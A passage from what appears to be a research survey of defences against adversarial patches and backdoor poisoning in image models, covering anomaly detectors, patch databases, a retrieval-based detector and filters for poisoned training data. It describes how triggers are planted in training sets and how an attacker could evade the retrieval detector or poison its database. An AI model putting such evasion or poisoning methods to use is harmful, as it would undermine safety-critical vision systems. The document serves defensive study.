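For the second token, M is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the divergence is 1.040 − ½(1.055 + 0.639) = 0.193. The third token has the same entropy as the reference, so a test based on entropy would miss it. But its divergence is the highest, because its large value is in a different position than in the reference.

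The defender uses clean images to set the threshold so that at most a chosen share of their tokens exceeds it. Even a share of 1% means about two false alarms per clean image. For simplicity, Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead alter the K highest-scoring tokens, with K set to 2, 4 or 8. They apply a random sequence of operations, such as limiting extreme values, to each of these tokens.

They found that altering half of a patch is enough to stop it from working, but this still requires some idea of the patch's size. Their threat model allows patches of up to about 5% of the image, or ten tokens, so at least five tokens must be altered for the largest patches. A K of 2 or 4 is too small for this, and a K of 8 works only if no more than three of the altered tokens fall outside the patch. In tests with two transformers, two datasets and four attacks, accuracy on patched images stayed within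 2 to 3% of accuracy on clean ones.

### Unusually strong activations

A universal patch has to overpower whatever else is in the scene, so it often produces very strong activations inside the network. Feature norm clipping, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2021, limits these directly. At each position in a layer, the network has a feature vector f, and the defence replaces it with

f · min(1, c/‖f‖)

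where ‖f‖ is the vector's length and c is the limit. If c is 10, the vector (24, 7), with a length of 25, shrinks to (9.6, 2.8), while (3, 4), with a length of 5, stays the same. The defence never has to decide whether a patch is present, though it protects less well against larger patches.

Other defences use strong activations to find the patch. In an early layer, Themis marks windows where enough activations exceed a threshold, then covers each one and checks whether the model's output changes. Zmask measures how far activations differ from their usual values and masks the pixels responsible.

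Saliuitl, a 2025 defence by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, applies a series of thresholds to each image and examines how the result changes. They object to using a single threshold because one that is too high misses weak patches, while one that is too low covers ordinary objects. For example, a clean image might have 400, 90, 12 and 0 strong positions at four rising thresholds, while a patched one has 400, 110, 45 and 40. The first two counts are similar, but at the two highest thresholds the patched image still has many strong positions and the clean image has few or none.

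A small network uses these curves to detect whether the image contains an attack. If it does, Saliuitl fills in the most strongly activated regions first and gradually extends the area, checking the model's output each time. Saliuitl makes no assumption about the number or shape of the patches, and it skips the repair step for images in which the network detects no attack.

Saliuitl is a partial exception among these methods because its small network needs attacked images for training. For object detection, however, Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained the network on one attack and tested it on another. They compared defences at settings that spoiled the same share of clean predictions. Saliuitl's recovery rate, the share of successful attacks it undid, was up to 97.81 percentage points higher than a competitor's in classification and up to 42.63 points higher in object detection. Where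 the gap was 97.81 points, the competitor undid at most about 2% of the attacks.

### Trying the region on other images

A real toaster also causes strong activations for "toaster", so a strong response does not prove an attack. SentiNet, which Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino proposed in 2018, uses a saliency map to find the region that contributed most to the classifier's answer. It then tests that region by pasting it onto a set of clean images and counting how many times the classifier's answer changes to match the original one.

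If pasting the region onto 100 photographs makes the model label 93 of them "toaster", the region is probably a patch. A region showing a real toaster should change fewer labels. SentiNet also pastes a harmless pattern of the same shape onto the images, because a large region can change the model's label just by covering the object.

The test depends on the patch being universal. A patch optimised for one scene may have little effect in others, and SentiNet would then treat it as harmless. The method also has to run the classifier many times for each image. Lin and colleagues add that saliency maps work poorly for object detectors, because a hiding patch looks similar to ordinary background in the maps.

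### Small patches in large scenes

Many anomaly measures become less reliable when the patch is a tiny part of the scene. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) calls this signal dilution. A 20 by 20 pixel patch covers 0.2% of a 416 by 416 image, but 2% of a 100 by 200 crop around the person wearing it. Its defence, APEX, therefore searches crops instead of the whole image.

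APEX finds the crops by running the object detector with a very low confidence threshold, such as 0.1. A hiding patch usually pushes the detector's confidence in a person below the normal threshold of about 0.5 but not to zero, so a low-confidence box remains. Within each crop, APEX combines a map of areas that still stand out after blurring with a map of abrupt edges. A general-purpose segmentation model then outlines the suspicious area, and an image-filling model replaces it.

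Wang and colleagues tested APEX on three datasets, with eight attacks and five object detectors. They report that it located patches, including tiny, irregular and naturalistic ones, more reliably than earlier defences, and that it lowered the success rate of printed patches. The cropping step is a weakness, because if an attacker can push the confidence below the lower threshold as well, APEX may never examine the area around the person.

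Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) target false alarms with another training-free defence in *False Positives Matter*. They report that it doubles overall accuracy in locating patches and significantly reduces the amount of clean image flagged by mistake.

### Moving an image back into the distribution

Most of these defences change the suspicious region and then let the model answer. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, give this a formal basis in OOD detection. Their ideal preprocessor replaces any image u with the nearest image that belongs to the distribution:

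f(u) = arg min over x′ of v(x′ − u), subject to c(x′) = 0

Here v measures the size of the change, and c is a function that equals 0 only for in-distribution images. A clean image already satisfies the condition, so it stays the same, while a patched image changes just enough to satisfy it.

Replacing an image with the nearest normal one suits patches better than rejecting it. With a patched stop sign, the goal is to make the pixels normal and keep the sign. The result can differ from the original photograph, perhaps showing a stop sign with a harmless sticker, which would be good enough if the model still recognises the sign.

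Nobody has an exact c for photographs, so Feng and colleagues approximate it with three rules for scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The first blacks out rectangles that have a lot of fine detail but no edges in the depth map, as a flat printed patch would. The second blacks out pixels surrounded by many different, highly saturated colours. The third divides all colours into 4,096 groups, counts as valid only the 1,362 that are common enough in the training images, and moves every other colour to the nearest valid one. Only the third rule follows the formal idea closely, since blacking out pixels does not produce the nearest normal image.

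A patch reduced mean AP from 44.67% to 19.33%, and the three rules restored it to 44.33% without lowering the score on clean images. Mean AP was 38.00% against a grey patch built to avoid the rules. The colour rule shows how hard it is to define what is normal from a limited training set. It changed an average of 286 clean pixels per training image but 4,798 per test image, more than the 2,813 patch pixels it changed. The test scenes evidently contained ordinary colours that were rare in training.

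### Why naturalistic patches escape

Naturalistic patches, such as those that look like a dog, are the hardest case for many defences. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, SAC's masks had almost no overlap with two kinds of naturalistic patch, and SAC changed AP under attack by no more than 0.2 points. This is partly because the naturalistic attacks were weaker, which left less AP to recover. Without any defence, AP was 73.5% and 71.2% under the two naturalistic attacks, compared with 34% to 44% under three ordinary ones.

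The usual explanation, on which NAPGuard relies, was that naturalistic patches contain less high-frequency detail. Zheng and colleagues plotted the frequency content of all five kinds of patch and found little difference between the naturalistic and the ordinary ones at high frequencies. They proposed that the two groups differ in their data distribution instead, and measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A standard image network extracts features from two sets of pictures, and

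FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

compares their means μ and covariances Σ. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower values mean that the sets are more alike. In their supplement, Zheng and colleagues give the distances for patches optimised against the object detector Faster R-CNN:

| Comparison | FID |
|---|---|
| Ordinary patches with each other | 57 to 75 |
| Naturalistic patches with ordinary patches | 149 to 173 |
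| The two naturalistic patches with each other | 138 |
| Ordinary patches with clean images | 91 to 127 |
| Naturalistic patches with clean images | 156 to 159 |

The ordinary patches form a cluster, and the naturalistic ones lie far from it and from each other, so a network trained mainly on the cluster has learned little about the naturalistic ones. TC-EGA, an ordinary patch made against YOLOv2, supports this explanation. It was also far from the other patches made against YOLOv2, and it also got past defences trained on patches. With NAPGuard, AP was 47.5% under TC-EGA and 72.9% under another ordinary patch.

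An anomaly method never learned the cluster, so these distances do not explain why a naturalistic patch would get past it. The distance from clean images should matter instead, and the naturalistic patches in the table are further from clean images than the ordinary ones. For patches made against another object detector, DDETR, the two groups were about equally far. The numbers are only a rough guide, since the dataset has one patch for each pair of attack and object detector, and FID is meant for large collections of images.

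The mismatch likely arises because FID uses features describing whole pictures, while many anomaly methods examine small regions. A 13-pixel block from a picture of a dog shows fur, with ordinary texture and entropy. The anomaly is the dog's face on a pedestrian's chest, which a method can detect only if it also uses the surrounding image.

The results of individual defences partly fit this account. PAD, which looks for regions that do not belong with the rest of the scene, had the highest AP under both naturalistic attacks, at 83.2% and 84.6%, but took about 32 seconds per image. NutNet, which examines each block on its own, reached 80.5% and 81.3%. NutNet's mask fitted one naturalistic patch better than it fitted two of the three ordinary patches, but it fitted the other naturalistic patch worse than all three. A natural appearance therefore does not reliably hide a patch from an anomaly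 method.

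## Databases of known patches

Anomaly methods don't need example patches for training, but networks that locate patches do, and every defence needs examples for testing. Several research groups have therefore published collections of patches. Defenders can use them to train a detector, test a defence, or check new images for known patches. How useful a collection is for each purpose depends on how closely its patches resemble the ones an attacker will use.

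### Four public collections

*APRICOT* (2019), the oldest of the main collections, contains photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Wu and colleagues built GAP to train and test NAPGuard, their network for locating naturalistic patches. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides patches made for image classifiers. Zheng and colleagues made APDE, the largest collection, to compare 11 defences.

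| Collection | Patches | Images | Models the patches attack | How the patches got into the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | 60 | 1,011 | 3 object detectors | Printed and photographed |
| GAP | 25 | 9,266 | Object detectors | Pasted in digitally |
| ImageNet-Patch | 10 | 50,000 | 3 image classifiers | Pasted in digitally |
| APDE | 94 | 94,000 | 11 object detectors | Pasted in digitally |

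Each patch in APRICOT is designed to make an object detector report an object that isn't there, from one of ten COCO classes. Some photographs show the patch from the front and others at a steep angle, and in some the cardstock has bent. MITRE, the US research organisation that hosts the collection, labels these differences, so a tester can check whether a defence fails at steep angles. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg et al. tried an attack detector trained on synthetic data and several anomaly methods, and found that both approaches could flag the patches effectively.

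GAP takes its patches from eight published attacks, and nine of its 15 naturalistic patches come from one of them, GNAP. Wu and colleagues sorted the test images into three levels of difficulty. An ordinary YOLOv5, trained on GAP to find patches, had an AP of 94.75% on the easiest level, 62.87% on the middle one and 27.14% on the hardest. Some of this decline is expected, because Wu and colleagues had used the same model's scores to assign patches to levels. NAPGuard scored about 84% on the middle level and 88% on the hardest, so a patch that is hard for one network to detect can be easier for another.

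*SpaNN* (2025) explains that NAPGuard had access to the attacks in the easiest level during training, so only the other two levels test it on unseen patches. On both of those levels, SpaNN detected attacked images better than NAPGuard. Like Saliuitl, SpaNN is a defence that examines each image at a series of thresholds. However, GAP contains only a few images without patches, so it gives little information about false alarms.

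Each patch in ImageNet-Patch pushes a classifier towards one class, such as "banana" or "typewriter keyboard". Pintor and colleagues made the patches with the method of Brown and colleagues, optimising each one against three classifiers at once to make it more likely to work on others. Making one patch took 5,000 passes over 20 training images. Other researchers can use the collection for a quick, approximate test of a new model without repeating this computation.

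APDE places each of its 94 patches on 1,000 images. The supplement by Zheng and colleagues shows that the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Of its 13 attack methods, only eight were run against all 11 object detectors. Three of those eight are versions of T-SEA that differ in how they update the patch, and two are versions of AdvTexture. These five account for 55 of the 94 patches. The 22 patches from the two naturalistic attacks all start from pictures of dogs.

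Researchers made all the patches in these four collections. None comes from an attack on a system in ordinary use.

### Testing on seen and unseen patches

Kumar and Agarwal measured how much an attack detector depends on having the patch in its training data. They pasted each of the ten ImageNet-Patch patches onto 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO. A pretrained network, either the convolutional VGG16 or the vision transformer ViT, converted each image into features. A simple classifier then learned from these features to separate patched images from clean ones.

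When the test images carried the same patch as the training images, VGG16 with an AdaBoost classifier did best, with 99.3% accuracy on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. Kumar and Agarwal then trained on each of the ten patches in turn and tested on the other nine. In this test, the best combination was ViT with a linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which averaged 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet.

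The share of patched images caught may have fallen more than these averages, because accuracy also counts clean images. Suppose half of the test images are clean and the attack detector classifies 97% of those correctly, which is about its overall accuracy on seen patches. An accuracy of 79.9% then means that it catches only 63% of the patched images. Kumar and Agarwal do not report separate error rates for clean and patched images.

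A designer who tested only on seen patches would also have chosen the wrong system. AdaBoost and random forest, the two best classifiers on seen patches, lost the most accuracy on unseen ones. VGG16 outperformed ViT on seen patches but did worse on unseen ones, where it averaged about 71% on COCO and 69% on ImageNet with the SGD classifier. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect results on seen patches "can provide a false sense of security".

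The choice of training patch also mattered. With ViT and SGD, training on one of the two best patches gave between 82% and 86% accuracy on the other nine, while training on the worst gave 73%. The researchers also tried to add variety by altering the colours and geometry of the training images, but with one of the best patches this raised accuracy only from 85% to 86%. Training on altered versions of one patch apparently does little to help a network generalise to others.

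Training on a single patch made this experiment harder than a real defender's task, since even GAP offers 25. But the test was also easier in one respect, because the "unseen" patches were closely related to the training patch. The same team had made all ten at the same size, with the same procedure and against the same three classifiers. Kumar and Agarwal did not report training on nine patches and testing on the tenth, which would have shown how much a small collection helps.

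### Retraining on a broader collection

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a larger collection helps by retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on APDE, leaving out several attacks, including AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. These two attacks hide people from object detectors and were optimised to keep working when cloth bends and stretches. The table shows the AP for detecting people who wear these patches, with each defence as originally trained and after retraining on three of the collections. Zheng and colleagues removed both attacks from every retraining set. A dash marks a combination without a result.

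| Defence | Unseen attack | Original | Retrained on APRICOT | Retrained on GAP | Retrained on APDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | AdvCloak | 4.17 | – | 63.19 | 71.29 |
| SAC | AdvTshirt | 34.27 | – | 45.06 | 64.47 |
| Ad-YOLO | AdvCloak | 18.29 | 14.43 | 21.04 | 22.36 |
| Ad-YOLO | AdvTshirt | 8.19 | 17.31 | 29.83 | 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | AdvCloak | 52.21 | 43.85 | – | 73.16 |
| NAPGuard | AdvTshirt | 50.21 | 41.27 | – | 70.89 |

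SAC's most striking result is on AdvCloak. The original network was nearly useless against the attack, but the retrained one did about as well as it did on some attacks it had trained on. It also overtook NutNet (64.14%) and PAD (59.04%), which never train on patches.

A smaller collection, GAP, produced most of that gain. With the two test attacks excluded, its 23 patches raised SAC to 63.19%. On AdvTshirt, however, GAP provided only about a third of APDE's improvement.

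A database with more patches is not necessarily better for training. APRICOT has more than twice as many patches as GAP, but training on it made three of the four results worse. One likely reason is that its patches make objects appear, while AdvCloak and AdvTshirt make people disappear. APRICOT also has far fewer images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the patches from the effect of the amount of data.

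Ad-YOLO gained only four points on AdvCloak, even with APDE, so a broad collection did not help every design equally. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the small gain, but having to recognise ordinary objects as well may again have held Ad-YOLO back.

Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.09 points across both seen and unseen patches, based on 21 results from three defences and seven attacks. The average gain was 9.6 points on the 15 results for attacks in the training set and 28.7 points on the six for unseen attacks. The gain on unseen attacks is larger partly because some defences started from such low scores.

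The retrained defences had also been trained on other patches made against the same object detectors as these attacks. Zheng and colleagues made the AdvCloak patches against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, and the AdvTshirt patch against YOLOv2. The training set contained eight other patches against each of those detectors. Ji and colleagues had found that patches made against the same model tend to look alike, so this overlap may explain some of the improvement. A stricter test would exclude from training both the attack and all other patches made against the same detector.

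### Looking patches up

Retraining a network for every new patch takes time and computation. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called visual retrieval-augmented generation (VRAG), which stores known patches and looks up similar ones when an image arrives. VRAG relies on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text.

To build the database, Kazoom and colleagues collected patches from the SAC paper, from an attack that makes naturalistic patches without access to the model's gradients, and from the method of Brown and colleagues. They pasted the patches onto ordinary photographs at random positions and sizes, and divided each photograph into a 5-by-5 grid. They used CLIP, an existing image encoder, to convert each patch, and each grid cell that overlapped a patch, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with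 similar content have similar embeddings. The database held 3,500 pairs of patches and images.

When a new image arrives, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the image into the same 5 by 5 grid.
2. CLIP computes an embedding E_i for each of the 25 cells.
3. The system compares each cell with every stored embedding E_d, using the cosine similarity S = (E_i · E_d) / (‖E_i‖ ‖E_d‖), and keeps the highest value for each cell.
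4. Cells with a similarity of at least 0.77 count as suspicious. For these, the system retrieves the most similar patches and some of the attacked images that contain them.
5. It gives the retrieved pictures to the vision-language model as examples, together with the new image, and asks whether the new image contains an adversarial patch. The model answers yes or no.

A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. A stored patch has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A cell with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the system retrieves the patch. A cell with the embedding (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.6, which is below the threshold.

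The database contains no harmless images, so the system should find no match for an ordinary photograph. The vision-language model then has to decide from the instructions alone. A shirt with a bright print might match a stored patch, and the model would then have to recognise that the resemblance is harmless.

### How much the stored examples contribute

The main test used 400 ImageNet images, half of them patched, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The table shows VRAG's percentage accuracy on the smallest and largest patches, with Gemini 2.0 as the vision-language model. "Lookup alone" flags an image if a cell resembles a stored patch, without using the vision-language model.

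| Test images | Patch size in pixels | Lookup alone | No examples | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, patches against ResNet-50 | 25 × 25 | 58.5 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet, patches against ResNet-50 | 65 × 65 | 62.5 | 60.3 | 91.3 | 99.2 |
| ImageNet, patches against ViT-B/16 | 25 × 25 | 59.5 | 58.8 | 86.8 | 93.5 |
| ImageNet, patches against ViT-B/16 | 65 × 65 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
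| APRICOT | 25 × 25 | 56.8 | 56.2 | 82.6 | 93.9 |
| APRICOT | 65 × 65 | 69.6 | 63.1 | 90.3 | 97.9 |

On the ImageNet images, the lookup and the vision-language model each did little better than guessing when used alone, but together they were highly accurate. Using more than four examples improved results only slightly. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, the best openly available model tested, came close to Gemini 2.0, scoring 96.2% on the largest patches in APRICOT.

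Another experiment suggests that the examples matter less than the table implies. Kazoom and colleagues compared several prompts for the vision-language model. Accuracy was 58% with a bare instruction and 98% with the full prompt, which included stored examples. A third prompt told the model to look for irregular regions first and then decide. Its published wording contains no examples, yet accuracy was 91.25%. If that prompt ran without examples, better instructions account for most of the improvement and the database for only the last seven points. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also gained little from examples on the largest patches against ResNet-50, scoring 91.0% without them and 91.5% with four.

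The accuracy in these tests is also weaker evidence about new patches than it might seem. The patches against ResNet-50 and the other two convolutional classifiers came from the method of Brown and colleagues, which had also supplied patches for the database. Kazoom and colleagues do not state that they excluded the test patches from the database. Accuracy was just as high for ViT-B/16, and that result is better evidence because the patches came from Patch-Fool, an attack that is not among the database's sources.

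Kazoom and colleagues used APRICOT's 873 test photographs, all of which contain a patch, so their result doesn't measure false alarms. A system that answered "yes" to every photograph would score 100%. The ImageNet test does include clean images, and Gemini 2.0, given four examples, separated them almost perfectly from patched ones. But clean ImageNet photographs seldom contain anything that looks as much like a patch as a sticker on a road sign does.

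VRAG's lead over other defences is hard to interpret. It scores up to 99% against the patches for ResNet-50, higher than the classifier's own 97.5% on clean images, so its score is presumably the share of correct yes-or-no answers about whether an image contains a patch. SAC, listed beside it with 65% to 70%, instead removes the patch so that the classifier can try again. VRAG does not tell an operator what the image shows.

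The method took about 2.25 seconds per image with Gemini 2.0, which is too slow for a moving car. It also had trouble detecting patches that blended into a noisy background. Small patches were harder to detect than large ones, possibly in part because of the grid. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 25-pixel patch fills at most a third of a grid cell, so the cell's embedding mostly describes the surroundings.

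### Who adds new patches

Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge that VRAG assumes a representative patch database. Adding a patch is quick because it only has to be pasted onto some images and encoded. Building the whole database took about 25 minutes on one processor and under four minutes on six. Finding new patches is harder. If VRAG misses a new kind of patch, nothing prompts anyone to add it, so the database grows only with patches that people discover in some other way. Kazoom and colleagues hope that future versions will identify missed patches automatically and use generative models to produce new ones.

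Maintenance of the public collections depends on the research groups that made them. Zheng and colleagues promise to keep adding attacks and defences to APDE. Wu and colleagues expect attackers to develop more kinds of naturalistic patch and plan to expand GAP. Kumar and Agarwal intend to add other kinds of manipulation to their dataset. None of the papers gives a schedule for these additions or a procedure for reporting a patch found in the field.

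Whoever maintains a database also has to check what goes into it. If VRAG stored every image that someone reported as an attack, a malicious user could submit pictures of a common road sign. Real signs would then match the database, and the vision-language model would receive the submitted pictures as examples of attacks.

### How a collection ages

A patch collection can become outdated as models change. The ten ImageNet-Patch patterns target architectures from 2012 to 2016. Pintor and colleagues found that the patches steered the three original classifiers to the intended class in 26% to 61% of images, but did so in no more than 11% for each of the 12 other models they examined in detail. For three models hardened by adversarial training, the rate was at most 0.5%. Kumar and Agarwal measured 0.7% on two vision transformers. The patches still lowered the accuracy of many models, but an attack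 detector that recognises all ten has only been shown to catch patches that mostly fail to steer modern classifiers to the intended class.

New cameras and scenes can have the same effect. GAP and APDE both paste their patches onto pictures from INRIA and COCO, resized to 416 by 416 pixels. NAPGuard, trained on GAP, lost about half its AP when patches appeared in high-resolution driving scenes. Adding more patches of the same kind to the same pictures would probably not fix this, but pasting the existing ones into driving scenes might. In the same test, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* found that even PAD, which needs no training, often missed the patches and sometimes flagged the buildings behind pedestrians instead.

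The worst failure in the retraining experiment involved AdvCloak, an attack from 2020 that predates both SAC and Ad-YOLO. Their training sets contained nothing similar enough to it, a gap that newer attacks did not cause. New attacks are a reason to update a collection, but its age therefore matters less than the kinds of patch it covers.

### What an attacker gains from seeing it

Publishing a collection of patches saves attackers some work. Pintor and colleagues suggest that other attacks could start from their patches and would then need less computation. APDE helps attackers more, because its patches are already optimised against 11 widely used object detectors. An attacker who knows which of these detectors a camera runs could begin with the matching patch. The benefit is modest, however, because the methods for making patches are also public.

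A database of known patches gives an attacker more information when a defence searches it directly than when a network is only trained on it. CLIP is freely available, so an attacker with a copy of VRAG's database could compute how closely a new patch resembles the stored ones, then add a penalty to the optimisation whenever the similarity exceeds 0.77. If this succeeded, the search would return no examples, and the vision-language model would have to judge the image from its instructions alone. With a trained network such as SAC, an attacker cannot tell directly from the training patches which new patches the network will miss, but could train a copy on the same data and test new patches against it.

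Keeping the whole collection secret would prevent other researchers from repeating the tests. A maintainer could instead publish most of the patches and hold back a few complete attack families. Developers could train on the public patches, and the maintainer could test the developers' defences on the rest, which the developers could not have seen.

### Can breadth replace constant updates?

The retraining experiment suggests that training on a broad collection of patches can protect a network against some attacks not in the collection. It cannot show that this protection will extend to future attacks, because the two held-out attacks date from 2020, while many of the training patches came from attacks published between 2021 and 2023. Later attacks often build on earlier ones, so training on them may already have exposed the network to much of what the held-out attacks use. A more realistic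 test would train on attacks published up to a certain year and test on later ones.

Making better use of the same patches can help as much as adding new ones. NAPGuard far outperformed the ordinary YOLOv5 on GAP's hardest level, although both trained on the same images. A larger collection of patches improved SAC's results on AdvCloak by a similar amount and Ad-YOLO's results by much less.

Adding new kinds of patch to a database is probably more useful than making frequent small updates. A network trained on APDE would learn little from another 11 versions of T-SEA, but it might learn more from a few naturalistic patches that don't show dogs. Updates are still necessary when an attacker finds a kind of patch unlike any in the database, and a defence that relies only on the database cannot detect when that happens.

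## Finding planted patches and foreign images in the training data

Most defences described so far assume that nobody has tampered with the training set. But large image collections come from the web or from outside contributors, and an attacker who can add images can train the model to output a chosen label whenever a patch appears. Images of unknown classes can also get in by accident. In either case, the defender has to search the training set itself.

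### A backdoor in numbers

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten classes. In one attack, they took photographs of cars, turned a single pixel (the smallest possible patch) brown in each, labelled the photographs "cat" and added them to the training set. The brown pixel looks like a speck of dirt.

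The marked cars lack the usual features of a cat, so the model also learns to associate a brown pixel with the label "cat". With 250 marked cars in training, about 0.5% of the training set, it labelled 83.3% of marked test cars as cats, and with 500 it labelled 92.0% as cats.

Accuracy on the ordinary test set was 92.4% in both cases, compared with 92.7% for a model trained on clean data. None of the 10,000 ordinary test images carries the mark, so testing on them never activates the backdoor.

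If an attacker labels pictures of cars as cats, someone looking through the cat pictures might notice them. Clean-label attacks avoid this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

### Spectral signatures

Marked cars and real cats are hard to separate by their pixels, but easier to separate by the model's inner features. The mark determines the label, so training amplifies it. Tran and colleagues exploit this as follows:

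1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each class, compute the feature vector R(x) of every image and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Find v, the direction in which these vectors vary most.
4. Give each image the score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose that 95% of the images labelled "cat" lie near 0 along v and the marked 5% lie near 10. The average is 0.5, so a real cat scores about 0.25 and a marked car scores about 90.

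The two groups are reliably separable if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μ are the groups' average features, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. Separation can succeed without meeting this condition, but the formula shows why rare poisons are harder to find.

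The filter missed 24 marked cars when there were 250 and none when there were 500. After retraining, the model classified at most 0.2% of marked test cars as cats. In a harder case, with marked planes labelled as birds, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the retrained model classified marked planes as birds only 2.0% of the time. A filter therefore doesn't have to find every poisoned image. The first model had learned the plane backdoor least well, and the filter missed few or no images when the mark almost always made that model give the planted label.

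The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and removes 1.5 times that many from every class, because the target class is unknown. With ten classes, a limit of 250 means discarding 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering divides the features of each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. This works only if poisoned images are a minority of the class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives their share as p/(q + p), where q is the class's original images and p is the added images, both as fractions of the original dataset. If a class makes up 10% of the data and an attacker adds 0.5%, the poisoned share is 4.8%. But if a rare disease makes up 2% of a medical dataset and the attacker adds another 2%, half the class is poisoned, and the smaller group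 could be the clean one.

*RPP* (2026) reports that spectral signatures found 93.1% of images with a simple patch trigger and activation clustering found 97.8%. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger, spectral signatures found only 12.1% of the poisoned images and activation clustering only 9.3%.

### PatchSearch

Self-supervised models learn from images without labels, so a defender cannot examine one class at a time. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested this case on ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 photographs. They pasted a 50 by 50 pixel patch onto half the images of one class, about 650 photographs or 0.5% of the set. They then trained a vision transformer on the set and added a simple classifier on top. The classifier was 70.6% accurate on clean images, compared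 with 70.5% without the attack, but it assigned 34.5% of patched images from other classes to the attacker's class.

Their defence, PatchSearch, looks for small regions that control the model's output:

1. It groups the training images into 1,000 clusters by their features. The clusters take the place of the missing classes.
2. For a given image, it computes a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to the cluster assignment, and cuts out the 60 by 60 pixel window with the highest values.
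3. It pastes this window onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the first image's cluster. The count is the image's poison score.
4. It scores two random images from each cluster, drops the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until no clusters remain. Only about 6% of the images ever need a score.
5. It pastes the 20 highest-scoring windows onto training images and trains a small network to distinguish the results from the originals. This network then checks the whole dataset.

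The pasting test resembles SentiNet's, but PatchSearch needs no trusted images. PatchSearch's last step is necessary because ranking images by poison score alone sometimes flagged too many clean ones.

PatchSearch found 98.8% of the patched images. It removed 1,567 images on average, about half of them clean. Retraining on the rest lowered the attack success rate from 34.5% to 0.8%, with 70.2% accuracy on clean images. When Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch on a dataset without patches, it still removed about 6,000 images, so a large number of removals is not proof of an attack.

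The patch attack worked on another model only 14.2% of the time, too weak an effect for PatchSearch to detect. The researchers solved this by searching with the more vulnerable transformer and then training the other model on the cleaned data. PatchSearch also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main objects in the image.

### Learning from a few known poisons

*Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2021) shows that a defender can learn to detect poisoned images from very few examples. Moayeri and Feizi trained two linear classifiers on the features of an existing self-supervised network, each with ten poisoned images from a different attack. In the test, an attacker added 25 poisoned images to a training set of 2,500. Removing every image that either classifier flagged reduced the average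 success rate of five attacks from 21.8% to 9.7%.

The result is weak evidence about patches, because the improvement was against two attacks that use no trigger and make the model misclassify one chosen image. The two backdoor attacks in the test succeeded at most 2% of the time even without a defence.

A more recent method, SAGE, uses two known poisons and 20 images that an expert has verified as clean, two from each class. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, train a network on a separate dataset to place similar images close together. They then estimate the probability that training image i is poisoned:

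ĝ_i = Σ_j exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ s_ij)

Here s_ij is the similarity between image i and verified image j, g_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ sets how much the closest matches count. With τ = 10 and a cutoff of 0.5, SAGE removes an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to all the clean images, because it scores 0.85. If its similarity to the clean images were 0.7, it would score 0.42 and stay.

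On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images from attacks without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 on average. It was less effective against a clean-label patch backdoor, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 89.7% to 27.2%. Activation clustering reduced the rate only to 89.2%. A third filter, FLARE, reduced it to 7.0% but discarded so much clean data that the model's accuracy fell to 55%.

Activation clustering did better than SAGE against Narcissus, with attack success rates of 4.3% and 13.1% respectively, but it lowered accuracy by about five points. This result is surprising given how few Narcissus images activation clustering found in *RPP*, and it suggests that a filter's performance depends heavily on the details of the test.

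SAGE assumes that poisoned images resemble each other. An attacker could make them more varied, which Han and colleagues did not test.

### Comparing images with trusted ones

A defender without known poisons can use trusted images alone. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, try to reproduce the features h of each training image as a weighted average of the features h_j of trusted images in the same class. The part left over is

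r = h − Σ_j α_j h_j

with weights α_j that are at least 0 and add up to 1. A cat in an unusual pose may match a mixture of several trusted cats, but no mixture of them reproduces the effect of the brown pixel.

Unusual clean images can also leave a large remainder, so SCR looks for a direction that many remainders in a class share. It selects the classes where this shared shift is much stronger than in the others and flags the images that lie far along it. Flagging images by the size of r alone lowered the average detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 70.2%.

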